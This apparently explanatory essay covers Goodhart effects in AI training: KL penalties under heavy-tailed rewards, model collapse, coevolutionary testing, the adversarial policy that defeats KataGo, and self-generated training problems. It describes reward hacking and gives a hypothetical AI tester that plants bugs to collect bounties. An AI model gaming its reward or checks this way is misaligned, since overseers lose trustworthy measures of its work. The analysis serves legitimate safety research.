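Even with a fixed reference point, a limit on divergence may not limit the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for a starting policy whose rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any reward M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε.

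The reason is that very large rewards don't have to be frequent to raise an average. To raise it by about c, a policy needs a reward of t or more only c/t of the time. The divergence this costs is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / Pr(reward > t) ).

With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the starting policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its average reward is 1.5. A new policy raises that chance to 10/t for one chosen t, but keeps the relative probabilities the same among outcomes with rewards above t and among the rest.

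| Chosen t | Chance of a reward above t, before | After | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 16.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 16.5 |

If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 15 would cost at least 112.5 nats.

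In the last row, the policy changes only one reply in a million. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, its average can therefore have changed by at most a millionth, while the average reward has risen elevenfold. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little too strong, because utility fails to improve but does not collapse.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could still raise utility. They are more worried about developers who adjust λ to hold the divergence at a set value. Once a few hacked replies receive an enormous reward, lowering the quality of all the others barely reduces the overall reward, and it frees some of the allowed divergence for more extreme hacks.

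The reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were close to normally distributed across 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, although its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Both reward models were small by current standards, and no search can cover every string.

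Light-tailed errors alone don't make the penalty safe, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are also independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall anyway, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on utility. In a simple example from a footnote in their paper, utility is normally distributed, and the proxy is exactly right about every option except those of middling utility, which it misjudges by a normally distributed error with an average of zero. The highest scores then go to middling options with large errors. Since real errors probably aren't independent of utility, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

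Capping the reward solves the problem of a heavy tail only if the extreme values are all mistakes, and some goals have heavy tails themselves. A share-trading agent whose reward is clipped to a fixed range would have no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one if both fell below that range.

### Penalties that grow faster

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how many times likelier a reply has become. The Rényi divergence averages a power of that ratio instead. For an order α above 1 it is

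D_α(q ‖ p) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ q(y) · ( q(y)/p(y) )^(α−1),

and as α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. At order 2, the three policies in the table have divergences of 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, so relying on rarer rewards now costs more instead of less.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a family of tails that includes many heavy ones, though not power laws such as 1/t³. At order 2 a standard inequality covers those too, as long as the rewards have a finite standard deviation σ:

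gain in average reward ≤ σ · √χ², where χ² = Σ q(y)²/p(y) − 1.

In the example σ is about 0.87, so no policy can gain 15 for less than 5.7 nats of order-2 divergence.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. With the KL penalty, a higher proxy score often went with a lower gold score, while with higher-order penalties the two scores rose together more steadily. This is good evidence for the remedy, but not for how often developers will need it, since Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models look light-tailed.

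As α grows without limit, the Rényi divergence depends only on the reply whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so limiting the divergence caps that factor. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same theorem, notes that such a cap still allows positive utility when errors are heavy-tailed. The cap also gives a guarantee that needs no reward model. If no reply may become more than 10 times as likely, a failure that the starting policy produced once in 10,000 replies can't occur more than once in 1,000, even if nobody anticipated it.

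In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use χ² to connect distance with the goal. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the situations the starting policy reaches, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ).

The proof splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the inequality above, the remainder can account for at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) of the proxy's gain, so anything beyond that must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. This guarantee depends on ρ as well as the distance, and to estimate ρ, somebody has to judge a sample of the starting policy's behaviour against the goal.

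Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that developers often measure the wrong distance between a trained policy and the original. In one simulation, a policy gives insulin to people with diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original in its individual actions, but patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each state (its occupancy measure). The two distances are the same for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts over many steps.

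### Mixing in outside data

When each model learns from its predecessor's output, retained data can serve as the reference point. Zenil and colleagues give a simple model of this. Let P be the distribution of the outside data and Q(t) the model's distribution in round t. If the next model learns from a mixture in which a share a(t) comes from outside, then

Q(t+1) = a(t) · P + (1 − a(t)) · Q(t).

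Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q(t+1) − P = (1 − a(t)) · (Q(t) − P).

Each round therefore multiplies the discrepancy by 1 − a(t), and what remains after several rounds is the product of these factors.

If every share is below 1, the discrepancy shrinks to zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity. Each round multiplies the discrepancy by 1 − a, where a is that round's share. Because 1 − a is never more than exp(−a), the product of these factors is at most exp(−sum of the shares), which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the shares from some round onwards total less than one half. The factors from those rounds then multiply to more than one half, and the earlier factors are all positive, so part of the discrepancy always remains.

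| Outside share in successive rounds | Discrepancy left after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 36% | 0.6% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 5% | 1% | None |

The factors in the last row are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/21 after 20 rounds. So the outside share can shrink towards zero and still remove the whole discrepancy, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

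This calculation assumes each model learns its mixture perfectly. With finite samples, every round also adds noise. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes if the shares add up to infinity and the sample size multiplied by the share grows without limit. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on with samples of 4, 9, 16 and so on would be enough.

### Model collapse

The loss of this reference point became a public concern in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The paper describes model collapse, in which successive generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before, gradually lose the original distribution. Rare things disappear first, because something expected to appear once on average in a training set has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it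 is missing, a model that copies the sample exactly will never produce it again.

The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. They measured each model's perplexity on the real text, which rises with prediction error. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Even without the original data, the later models learned some of the task, but their output became stranger. The first model trained on generated text mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires when continuing a passage about English church towers.

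Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the old data before training a new model. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. In every round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse at predicting the original stories, whereas accumulating it left them as good as before or slightly better. Equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, only more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't explain the difference.

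For linear regression the researchers could calculate the effect exactly. Let E be the error of a model trained on real data alone. After n rounds the error is

nE if new data replaces old, and E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulates.

Under accumulation, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when added, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, accumulating the data multiplies the error by 1.63, compared with 100 for replacing it. The share of real data in the accumulating set still falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, as in the last row of the table above. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

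When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose with accumulated data, though far more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major features but no longer had details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) was much more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally fails to prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of collapse. The paper compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and counts a lasting gap as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit. An error that settles at 1.64 times its original size is therefore a collapse only under the first definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions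 of model collapse in 28 papers.

They forecast that training on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data will not make models useless. But they expect models to lose some rare material, at a rate nobody yet knows, and warn that minority groups may suffer most from this. They also point out that total collapse would be slow in the simplest model of repeated copying, because the number of rounds it takes is proportional to the amount of data. With roughly a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse, though rare material would disappear much sooner.

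Papers from 2026 mostly agree that models collapse when synthetic data completely replaces real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for a simple statistical model, and also proves that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome in that model. In the mixing formula, though, a constant 1% would still leave 37% of the original discrepancy after 100 rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends accumulating data and keeping a high proportion of it real, and cites evidence that even a small share of synthetic data can do some damage. Researchers have not yet settled how much damage a realistic mixture does to a large model.

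### What an anchor costs

Anything that keeps a loop near its starting point also makes improvements harder to reach. Under the KL penalty, a reply that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. A reply with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 13.8λ higher, where λ is the penalty's weight, to become as likely as one the starting policy nearly always gave. The required difference is the same whether the unlikely reply is a brilliant solution or a hack.

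The simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues show how much true reward can be lost, because the researchers could also train policies directly on the true reward. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is shorter journeys and the proxy is average speed, which the policy learned to raise by blocking the on-ramps. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political cost. All scores below are true rewards, and higher (less negative) is better.

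| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no anchor | Proxy, best anchor | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain achieved with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |

Without an anchor, all three policies ended up far worse than they started, so the anchors clearly helped. But in the pandemic task, even the best anchor achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, and the usual KL penalty on actions reached only −12.20, almost exactly the starting score. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, so developers who can't measure it would probably do worse.

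*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains why the results can vary so much. A penalty can produce a nearly optimal policy only if the starting policy or the proxy is already good enough. If neither is, a strong penalty keeps the policy mediocre and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

Some researchers therefore try to do without the penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a range of plausible candidates for the true reward function and train the policy to limit how far it could fall short of the best policy under any of them. Its gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods. The method still uses KL divergence to measure drift, which helps set the width of the range. *iADD* (2026) reports that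 a KL penalty reduced reward hacking in an image generator but did not match the paper's own method, which has no such penalty. Both papers tested their own methods, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

Retained data has a similar drawback. Under the mixing formula, the model gradually loses every difference from the outside data, including those where the model was right. Suppose people's writing repeats a misconception 30% of the time and a model has learned to repeat it only 10% of the time. If 5% of each round's training data comes from that writing and the rest from the latest model, the model will repeat the misconception 23% of the time after 20 rounds.

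## Adversaries as a source of feedback

An adversary can show what is wrong with the current candidate by finding individual cases where it fails. A KL penalty or a store of old data can slow a loop down, but doesn't identify these errors. In the absolute-value task, a single failing input showed that a program was wrong even though it had passed every test. If the adversary keeps learning, it can also make its tests harder as the candidate improves and focus them on the candidate's remaining errors.

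### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are out of order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Any network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every other list too, so testing the eight such lists of length three is enough to prove that this one works. Without its last comparison, the network fails only on 1, 1, 0, so a test chosen at random from the eight would miss the fault seven times out of eight.

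Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, searched for short networks that sort 16 numbers. The best known network had 60 comparisons. Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network on a sample of the 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones, and let the better half reproduce. The best evolved network had 65 comparisons, the same number as a design from 1962.

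Hillis found two reasons for this. First, the population settled on a few decent designs that could not improve without first getting worse. Second, after the first few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the scores barely distinguished one network from another. If a network fails on 64 of the 65,536 lists, for example, 15 random tests have only about a 1.5% chance of including one of those lists.

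Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number of those cases that a neighbouring network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied, which lowered the design's score and allowed other designs to spread. The best network now had 61 comparisons. Runs with a fixed scoring rule tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with evolving tests showed no sign of this after tens of thousands.

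Hillis reports only the best network from each method, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck, although he says that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster. Every run also began with 32 comparisons copied from known networks. No network could have fewer than 60 comparisons, so the search could equal the record but not beat it.

The parasites determined which lists to test, but they didn't judge whether a network had sorted them. That depended only on whether the output was in order. Without that external check, a parasite could have raised its score by marking correct outputs as wrong.

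### Programs that play themselves

In self-play, a program's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, used about the simplest form possible. Their first champion was a neural network with all of its roughly 4,000 parameters set to zero. They improved it by hill-climbing, judging each altered network by its play against the current champion, and ended up with a competitive player. Backgammon may suit this method unusually well, since the dice force both sides into positions that neither would have chosen. Similar simple methods have done less well in other games.

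KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, uses a more elaborate form of self-play. Before each move it searches through possible continuations. Its neural network then learns to predict which move the search will choose and who will win the game.

The rules of a game determine who won, so a program can learn from self-play without any human judgement of its moves. But each result covers only one game against one opponent. In self-play, the program learns to beat its current self, which is a proxy for the goal of beating any opponent. Its win rate against an identical copy averages 50% however well it plays, so that rate can't be used to measure progress.

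### Going in circles

A rock-paper-scissors player who always picks the move that beats the opponent's last one will never get better at the game overall. The same can happen in games where players change their strategies gradually.

Suppose one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be low, while the other chooses y and wants it to be high. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. At each step, both players adjust their numbers slightly, in the direction that helps against the other's current number. With a step size of η,

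new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx.

Against the old y, the new x gives a product of xy − ηy², which is lower than before unless y is zero. Against the old x, the new y gives xy + ηx², which is higher unless x is zero. Both players are therefore doing better against the opponent they have just faced. But if we square the two equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²) · (x² + y²).

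With steps of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 100 steps it has grown by 64%. A pair that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 circles the solution once in about 63 steps, and is then at x = 1.37 with y close to zero.

One common remedy is to let the two sides take turns. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists this among the ways to stabilise competing populations. If y responds to the new x instead of the old one, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the players stop moving outwards but still circle the origin forever at roughly the same distance.

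The players' average position approaches the solution, even though their positions at individual steps do not. Because y changes by η times the current x at each step, the average of x over T steps equals the total change in y divided by ηT. When the players take turns, y stays within fixed limits, so this average shrinks towards zero as T grows. The same argument works for y.

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) study cycling in simple games with numbers. They distinguish a player's perceived performance (its success against current opponents) from its performance on an external measure. A population can "chase its own tail", as they put it, while appearing to improve at each step.

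In one of their games, each player is a set of numbers and the external goal is to have high ones. Two players compare only the number on which they are closest, and whoever has the higher value there wins. The following invented sequence has two numbers per player, and each player beats the one above it:

| Player | First number | Second number | Total | How it beats the player above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
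| A | 4 | 5 | 9 | |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | Second number, 6 against 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | First number, 2 against 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | First number, 3 against 2 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 2 | Second number, 2 against 1 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | First number, 1 against 0 |

After five straight wins, the total has fallen from 9 to 1. Player A would beat every player in the table except B. Evolution need not take such an unlucky path, but Noble reports in *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a set of lecture slides on these games, that the contests can push true performance down and that random drift is not the cause. More generally, according to *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, a change in opponents over time does not by itself guarantee overall progress.

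Keeping old opponents helps. A "hall of fame" stores the best individual of each generation, and later candidates play against the stored ones as well as their contemporaries. In the table, C would have had to play A and would have lost. But after 1,000 generations the archive contains 1,000 old opponents, 40 times as many as a current population of 25. The tests then hardly change from one generation to the next, and the search can get stuck at a local maximum again, as Hillis's did with fixed scoring.

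### An opponent too strong to learn from

An adversary can also be too good. In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) evolved two populations of 25 players, which they call hosts and parasites. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. Every string began as all zeros, and each player's score came from games against five members of the other population.

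When mutations were equally likely to produce a one or a zero in both populations, competition drove both to the maximum of 100 ones. A second setup made the game easier for the parasites by having a mutated digit become a one 75% of the time in parasites but only 25% of the time in hosts. In the run shown, both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150. Then every parasite had more ones than every host it played against, so all the hosts scored 0 and all the parasites scored 1.

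With identical scores, selection has nothing to work on, and mutation alone decides what happens. Each digit mutates with probability 0.005 per generation. If β is the chance that a mutation produces a one, a string with n ones changes on average by

0.005 · (100β − n)

per generation. Half of the distance to 100β therefore disappears in about 138 generations. The parasites drifted up to about 75 ones and the hosts fell back to about 25, losing half of what they had gained. Chance was very unlikely to bring them back within reach of each other.

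A test is useful for selection only if some candidates pass it and others fail. If two candidates each pass with probability p, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one passes is 2p(1 − p). This chance is highest, at 50%, when p is 50%. It is zero when everyone passes or everyone fails, a situation researchers call disengagement.

One remedy is to stop rewarding adversaries for winning every time. In a method called reduced virulence, an adversary that beats a share x of its opponents has a fitness of

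f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is a number between 0.5 and 1 that sets the most rewarding share of wins.

| Share of opponents beaten | Fitness at v = 1 | At v = 0.75 | At v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At v = 1, stronger adversaries are always fitter. At v = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which is twice the chance that a test separates two candidates, so the fittest adversary is the one that provides the most information about its opponents.

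The right value of v depends on how uneven the contest is, and an older method adjusts it automatically. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared that method with their own, which replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst, and some of the trailing population's worst members with its best. Their method kept the two populations engaged in all 50 trials for 38 of the mutation settings they tested, compared with 12 for the older method. Yet the two methods found the best possible host about equally often, so a loop that optimises the closeness of the contest for its own sake may gain very little.

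*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) provides similar evidence. It describes an attempt to reward individuals for producing widely varying scores among their opponents, which failed because such individuals usually posed little challenge. A test can separate candidates well on something that has little to do with the goal.

### Settling for mediocrity

Two adversaries can stay evenly matched for a long time without either getting better. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* describes a "mediocre stable state", in which competing populations keep returning to the same few strategies. The phrase comes from a 1998 paper by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack on arms races in coevolution.

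Suppose one population generates coin tosses and another tries to predict them. We want generators that are truly random and predictors that can handle any generator. But the populations can also settle into a state where half of the generators always produce heads and half always produce tails, while half of the predictors always guess heads and half always guess tails. Every individual then wins half of its contests on average, and none can gain by switching between heads and tails.

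The scores are the same as they would be with perfect random play, so they can't distinguish the two states. An outsider could tell them apart immediately, because a predictor that always guesses tails will lose every time to a coin that always lands heads. Competitive scores have this problem in general because one side's win is the other's loss, so the two populations' average win rates always add up to 1, whether both have improved or both have got worse. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, call monitoring such systems inherently difficult, because a competition need not supply an external measure.

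Ficici and Pollack tried to prevent this by adding a third population. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe it, a test earned a reward if it was easy for a "friendly" population and hard for a "hostile" one. Random noise fails this standard because it is hard for both populations, as does a trivial pattern, which is easy for both. The test population therefore has to produce solvable problems, which a purely hostile adversary is not rewarded for doing.

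### How an amateur-level player beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play seems likely to leave few weaknesses in a Go program. The rules determine who wins every game, and one such program, KataGo, had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Some researchers had also argued that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players get stronger, so that at a high level, if A beats B and B beats C, A should nearly always beat C.

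In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It started from random play and trained against a series of fixed versions of KataGo, from early ones to the strongest. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position and use the outputs to plan its own moves.

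The first successful attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The adversary left scattered stones in territory that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed too early. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but the scoring rules common in computer Go leave them on the board, so KataGo lost on points. This is arguably a technicality, although KataGo had trained under the same rules.

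The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. This barely affected its strength, and the passing trick no longer worked. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time.

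| Attack | Opponent | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Original KataGo | None | 99.9% |
| Ring | Repaired KataGo | None | 100% |
| Ring | Repaired KataGo | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring | Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The ring attack doesn't depend on a quirk of scoring. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by themselves.

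A second repair, training KataGo against the attack, did not remove the underlying weakness either. Self-play presumably failed to expose it because such rings seldom form when KataGo plays itself. Even extensive practice against an opponent with the same weakness will not reveal it.

Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so even at a superhuman level Go can behave like rock-paper-scissors. If we ranked Go players by their results against KataGo, the adversary would come first. According to the abstract, it wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Under the Elo system, which chess and Go organisations use to rate players, that corresponds to a lead of about 600 points over KataGo, the strongest public Go program.

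The adversary had some advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks. KataGo could not adapt during the adversary's training, and the adversary could query KataGo's network without limit. Finding this serious fault still took a lot of computation, though at most 14% as much as training KataGo. KataGo's games against itself had not revealed the fault.

### When one model sets the problems

Developers of language models have adapted self-play to tasks other than games. Chen and colleagues use the term for training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. For example, one part of the system may propose problems and another solve them. Some versions start with only a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training.

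The setter has the same difficulty as Hillis's parasites. The solver learns nothing from comparing its attempts at a problem if they are all right or all wrong, so it makes sense to reward the setter for problems that the solver gets right about half the time. One such reward is 4p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This is the reduced-virulence formula at v = 0.5.

To calculate p, someone or something has to know the right answers. If nothing outside the two models supplies them, the solver's majority answer can stand in, as it does when a model trains on its own votes. The setter's reward then pushes the vote towards the point where it is least reliable. Suppose each problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the solver makes nine independent attempts:

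| Solver's chance of being right on each attempt | Setter's reward | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.96 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

The problems that earn the most reward are those on which the majority answer is no more reliable than a coin toss. In practice the majority is usually more reliable than that, because wrong answers tend to be scattered. A right answer that appears 40% of the time can still be the most common one if the other 60% is divided among many mistakes. Even so, the reward favors problems on which the majority is less reliable.

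The setter can also get an even split by writing a bad problem. "How many months have 28 days?" can be answered "one" or "twelve", and if the solver alternates between the two, the setter gets the maximum score. If ambiguous questions are easier to write than hard ones, they will probably become more common. An even split alone doesn't show whether a problem is at the limit of the solver's ability or is badly written.

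There are two main ways to bring in outside information. One is to use a verifier. The setter can write a short computer program and a question about what it will print, and running the program gives the correct answer even if the solver never finds it. An automatic check can discard programs that crash or give a different result each time. The other way is to give the setter documents that the solver doesn't see. If the setter uses an accident report to write a question about which part of a bridge failed first, the answer can be right even though neither model could have answered the question beforehand.

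Running a program gives an answer that is almost certainly correct, but only to questions that a program can express. Documents cover far more of the world, but they may be wrong, and the setter may misread them. Neither shows whether a problem is worth solving. A setter could earn full marks indefinitely by posing multiplications just long enough that the solver gets half of them wrong, and the solver would learn little besides multiplication.

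Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers and found that using only the easiest third of the problems delayed its collapse. A problem setter that is rewarded when the solver's answers split evenly moves the solver towards harder problems instead, so without a verifier the collapse would probably start sooner.

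Wilson and colleagues found that scattered wrong answers mostly cancel within a large batch. But a setter that has been rewarded for one kind of bad problem will tend to write many more like it, and the resulting errors don't cancel because they share a pattern.

### Testers and cheats

A tester looks for cases where a high score does not achieve the goal, and so does someone gaming a measure in adversarial Goodhart. The two need much the same skills and could use the same program. The ring attack gives KataGo examples of a mistake to correct during training, but a weak player could also use it to win a cash prize in a tournament.

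A tester is rewarded for handing over a failing case, so each success makes the candidate easier to improve. Someone gaming the measure, by contrast, gains only while the fault remains, so they have an incentive to keep quiet about it. The absence of reported faults is therefore good evidence that the candidate is sound only if capable testers have looked for faults and would have gained by reporting them.

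A tester rewarded for the number of faults it finds may not test honestly, because that number is a proxy too. It can report the same fault in twenty slightly different forms, or submit a test that no correct program could pass. The setter that writes ambiguous questions has started cheating in this way, though nobody intended it to. Hillis's parasites couldn't cheat this way because they could only choose lists of the right length, and an independent check decided whether the network had sorted them.

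The tester also must not be able to change the thing it tests. The bounty on rat tails in Hanoi led some residents to farm rats. Similarly, an AI agent that earns a reward for every bug it finds and can edit the program could add bugs and then report them.

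## How practitioners detect that a proxy has diverged

A tester reports failing cases one at a time, but the people running a loop also need to know whether the score as a whole still tracks the goal. To find out, they have to compare the score with something else, such as a second measure, the judgement of people who would use the work, or the agent's behaviour on a task it can pass only by cheating.

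### A second test for the same pupils

One of the clearest cases comes from American schools. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and rewarded or penalised schools according to their results. Scores rose quickly. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the rise reflected real learning by comparing KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that only a sample of pupils took and that had no consequences for their schools.

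In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores did not rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but several times as much on KIRIS. Pupils who had learned to read better should have scored higher on any reasonable reading test, so the reading gain was probably specific to KIRIS.

The comparison is harder to interpret when the second test rises too. Tests differ in content, so even real learning may only partly carry over from one to the other. Let G be the gain on the state test, r the share of it that is real, and c the share of real learning that the second test picks up. Then

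gain on the second test = c · r · G.

Suppose the state test rises by 0.4 standard deviations and the second test by 0.2. If 70% of a real gain on the state test carries over to the second test, about 71% of the state test's rise was real. If only 50% carries over, all of it was. Nobody knows this percentage precisely, but that matters much less when the second test doesn't rise at all, because then none of the gain was real if real gains carry over at all. Simply comparing the two trends is therefore useful only when they are very far apart, according to CRESST (2003), a report from a US research centre on educational testing. A more sensitive method is to find out which aspects of performance improved more than others, and compare these with what people conclude from the score. For example, if pupils improve at sums in the state test's usual format but not at the same sums in another format,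 a parent who concludes that they are better at arithmetic is mistaken.

People working inside a loop may already know that the proxy has diverged from the goal. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that Kentucky educators attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

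A small check against a second measure can also show that a larger check is needed. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* reports that RAND researchers had tested pupils in a few Texas schools for another study and noticed that the results were unusually related to scores on the state test. The schools weren't representative, so the researchers then compared state and NAEP scores for the whole of Texas.

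### A gold score at every level of pressure

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model the way Koretz and Barron used NAEP, and Guo and colleagues kept a set of final games out of SEAL's decisions for the same reason. With best-of-n sampling, developers want to know how the gold score changes as n increases. The obvious method requires a great many replies, because developers have to draw n replies, get the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, and repeat this many times for every n.

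OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a more economical estimator. Draw N replies to a prompt, where N is at least n, and get both scores for each. Then imagine every possible set of n replies from the N, take the gold score of the reply that the proxy would choose from each set, and average the results. Nobody has to list the sets. Rank the replies by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to N. The reply at rank i wins a set only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 replies below it. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average is then

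Σ gold(i) · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N.

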